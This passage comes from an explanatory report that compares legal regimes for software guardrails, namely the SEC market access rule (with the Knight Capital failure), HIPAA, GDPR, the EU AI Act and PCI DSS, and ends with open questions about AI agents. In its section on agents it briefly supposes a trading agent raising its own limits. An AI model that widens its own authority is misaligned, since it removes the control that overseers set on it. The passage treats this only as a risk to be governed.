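Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $5 million, and the customer's trading agent has already used $4.8 million of it. If the agent proposes to buy another $300,000 of shares, the total would be $5.1 million, so the control must reject the order. If the agent instead sends a $100,000 order, receives no reply and sends it again, the duplicate check should stop the second order even though both would fit within the limit.

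The rule also requires human oversight, although nobody has to approve each order. Surveillance staff must immediately receive reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, fix problems promptly, and have its chief executive certify each year that the controls comply.

A failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, in August 2012 shows why the check has to happen immediately before orders reach the market. A faulty software update reactivated old code on one of Knight's servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

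Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to a control that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool tracked positions after trades had happened. The system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

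The rule doesn't specify what an order system should do when its checking program crashes. But sending orders unchecked would defeat the rule's purpose, so a broker should fail closed by blocking new orders. The broker may still need a separate, controlled way to cancel open orders or reduce a dangerous position, because blocking everything could leave it exposed to losses.

### The regimes compared

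Each row of the table lists what one regime requires of an organisation that uses guardrails. No single product feature would meet all the requirements in a row.

| Regime | What must be blocked | What must go to a person | What must be recorded | When the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health privacy law | Uses and disclosures that no provision permits | Unusual disclosures that need individual review | Activity in systems with electronic patient records | Respond to incidents and keep emergency access available |
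| GDPR | Processing without a legal ground, or beyond what the purpose requires | Significant decisions, unless an exception allows full automation | Evidence of compliance, and every personal data breach | Restore access promptly, and report a breach unless risk is unlikely |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Depends on the system's purpose and risks | Oversight, with power to override and stop the system | Events needed to identify risks and monitor the system | Withstand faults, possibly with backup or fail-safe plans |
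| PCI DSS | Access that no assigned permission covers | Approval of access rights | Access to card data and refused attempts | Alert staff, restore the control, and document the cause and duration |
| Market access rule | Orders over set limits, erroneous orders and prohibited orders | Trade reports and the yearly certification | The controls, procedures and yearly reviews | Fix problems promptly, with no express rule on failing closed |

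The market access rule is the easiest to turn into a guardrail because it refers to amounts, prices and lists that a program can check, though the broker still has to choose the limits. Data minimisation is much harder because it depends on why someone needs the data.

An organisation subject to several sets of rules can't always resolve conflicts between them by applying the strictest block. The GDPR gives patients a right to a copy of their data, normally within one month. If the Dublin branch's guardrail refused all requests for full charts, it would prevent excessive disclosures, but the branch would also miss that deadline.

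### Why a passed check is not compliance

A guardrail's approval means that a call satisfied the organisation's policy. It shows that the organisation complied with the law only if the policy covered everything the law requires, the guardrail had correct facts, and the organisation met its duties outside the call. These three conditions are rarely all met.

The law explicitly requires brokers to have automated checks. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists common failings in its publication *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business. Others couldn't show why their limits were reasonable, or let staff change them during the day without adequate approval.

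A broker that sets a $1 billion limit for a customer that normally trades $1 million a day could be breaking the rule, even if every order passes the check. FINRA also criticises firms that rely on several separate controls without considering the combined risk. The total of all orders can be too risky even when each control approves its own share.

The AI Act's 2026 amendment applies a similar standard to its new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. It lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the measures providers might use, but treats measures as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the chance of generating them. A guardrail that people can easily get around is therefore not enough.

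Some legal duties do call for a technical check. PCI DSS, for example, requires a default-deny setting, which an assessor can inspect. The clinic would still have to show that the setting covers every system with card data and that staff granted the right permissions. A working check therefore proves compliance with only part of the standard, although a missing one can be enough to prove that an organisation is not compliant.

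### What a vendor's mapping shows

Vendors often publish tables that match their product's features to provisions of a law, such as "audit log" to Article 12 of the AI Act or "purpose control" to the GDPR. These tables can help the clinic find the relevant settings, but they are weak evidence of compliance because the vendor chose the provisions, interpreted them and filled in the table, usually without seeing how the customer uses the product.

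A feature can also do less than its name implies. For example, a vendor could map Mondl and colleagues' purpose-of-access rule to a legal limit on the purposes for which data may be accessed, although the rule only checks for the words "patient care".

Official recognition carries much more weight under the AI Act. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard, a technical standard published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The others were still in development, so a vendor could not yet claim this presumption for its logging, human oversight or robustness. Even the EU's official codes of practice do not give this presumption.

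Regulators' own explanations can also have limited force, though they have more authority than a vendor's table. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) warns that its answers are staff views, not rules, and that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them.

PCI DSS states that using a compliant service provider does not make the customer compliant. Similarly, the market access rule lets a broker use outside technology but requires it to keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for tasks assigned to another broker. Even then, the broker with market access keeps overall responsibility, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

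The clinic would get better evidence by running its usual guardrail tests on the product in its own setup. It could first ask which version of the law the table covers, which rule implements each provision and which duties remain with the customer. A mapping of the AI Act from early 2026, for example, would already have the wrong start dates for high-risk systems. An independent assessor's report would add more evidence if it covered the same version and configuration of the product.

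### Where agents do not fit

These rules mostly assume that a person makes choices and software follows instructions. An agent does some of both, so several questions remain unsettled.

PCI DSS has separate requirements for people's accounts and application accounts. The clinic's agent would normally have an application account, but it chooses which records to open, as an employee would. If a billing clerk asks about one payment and the agent opens ten customers' card records, it is unclear whether she counts as having accessed the other nine, even if the log shows both the agent's account and her request.

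FINRA requires certain staff who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies to register. This requirement works when an employee writes a strategy and a program carries it out. If an agent devises a new strategy, the responsible employee may be the person who set its goal, the person who approved its tools, or someone who never saw the strategy. The broker should at least prevent the agent from raising its own limits, since FINRA expects firms to control and document changes to those limits.

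The GDPR refers to a decision, but an agent may reach a result through dozens of small steps. It might search a patient's record, summarise it, rank her below others and offer the last appointment to someone else. The credit-score ruling suggests that the ranking could already be the decision, so a person who only confirms the final booking would be acting after the decision was made.

The AI Act mentions agents only briefly in its 2026 amendment, which puts "Agentic AI" in a list of emerging technologies. The list defines which kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine and sets no requirements for tool calls or guardrails. The Act's risk categories depend largely on the purpose a provider specifies, but a user can give a general agent a new purpose by writing a new instruction. If the Dublin branch used an office agent to sort emergency patients, the agent could become high-risk,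 and the branch could take on its provider's duties.

The Act also leaves unclear how much an agent can change before it loses the exemption for systems already on the market. It refers to significant changes in a system's design, but doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model, adding a payment tool or loosening a guardrail rule would count.
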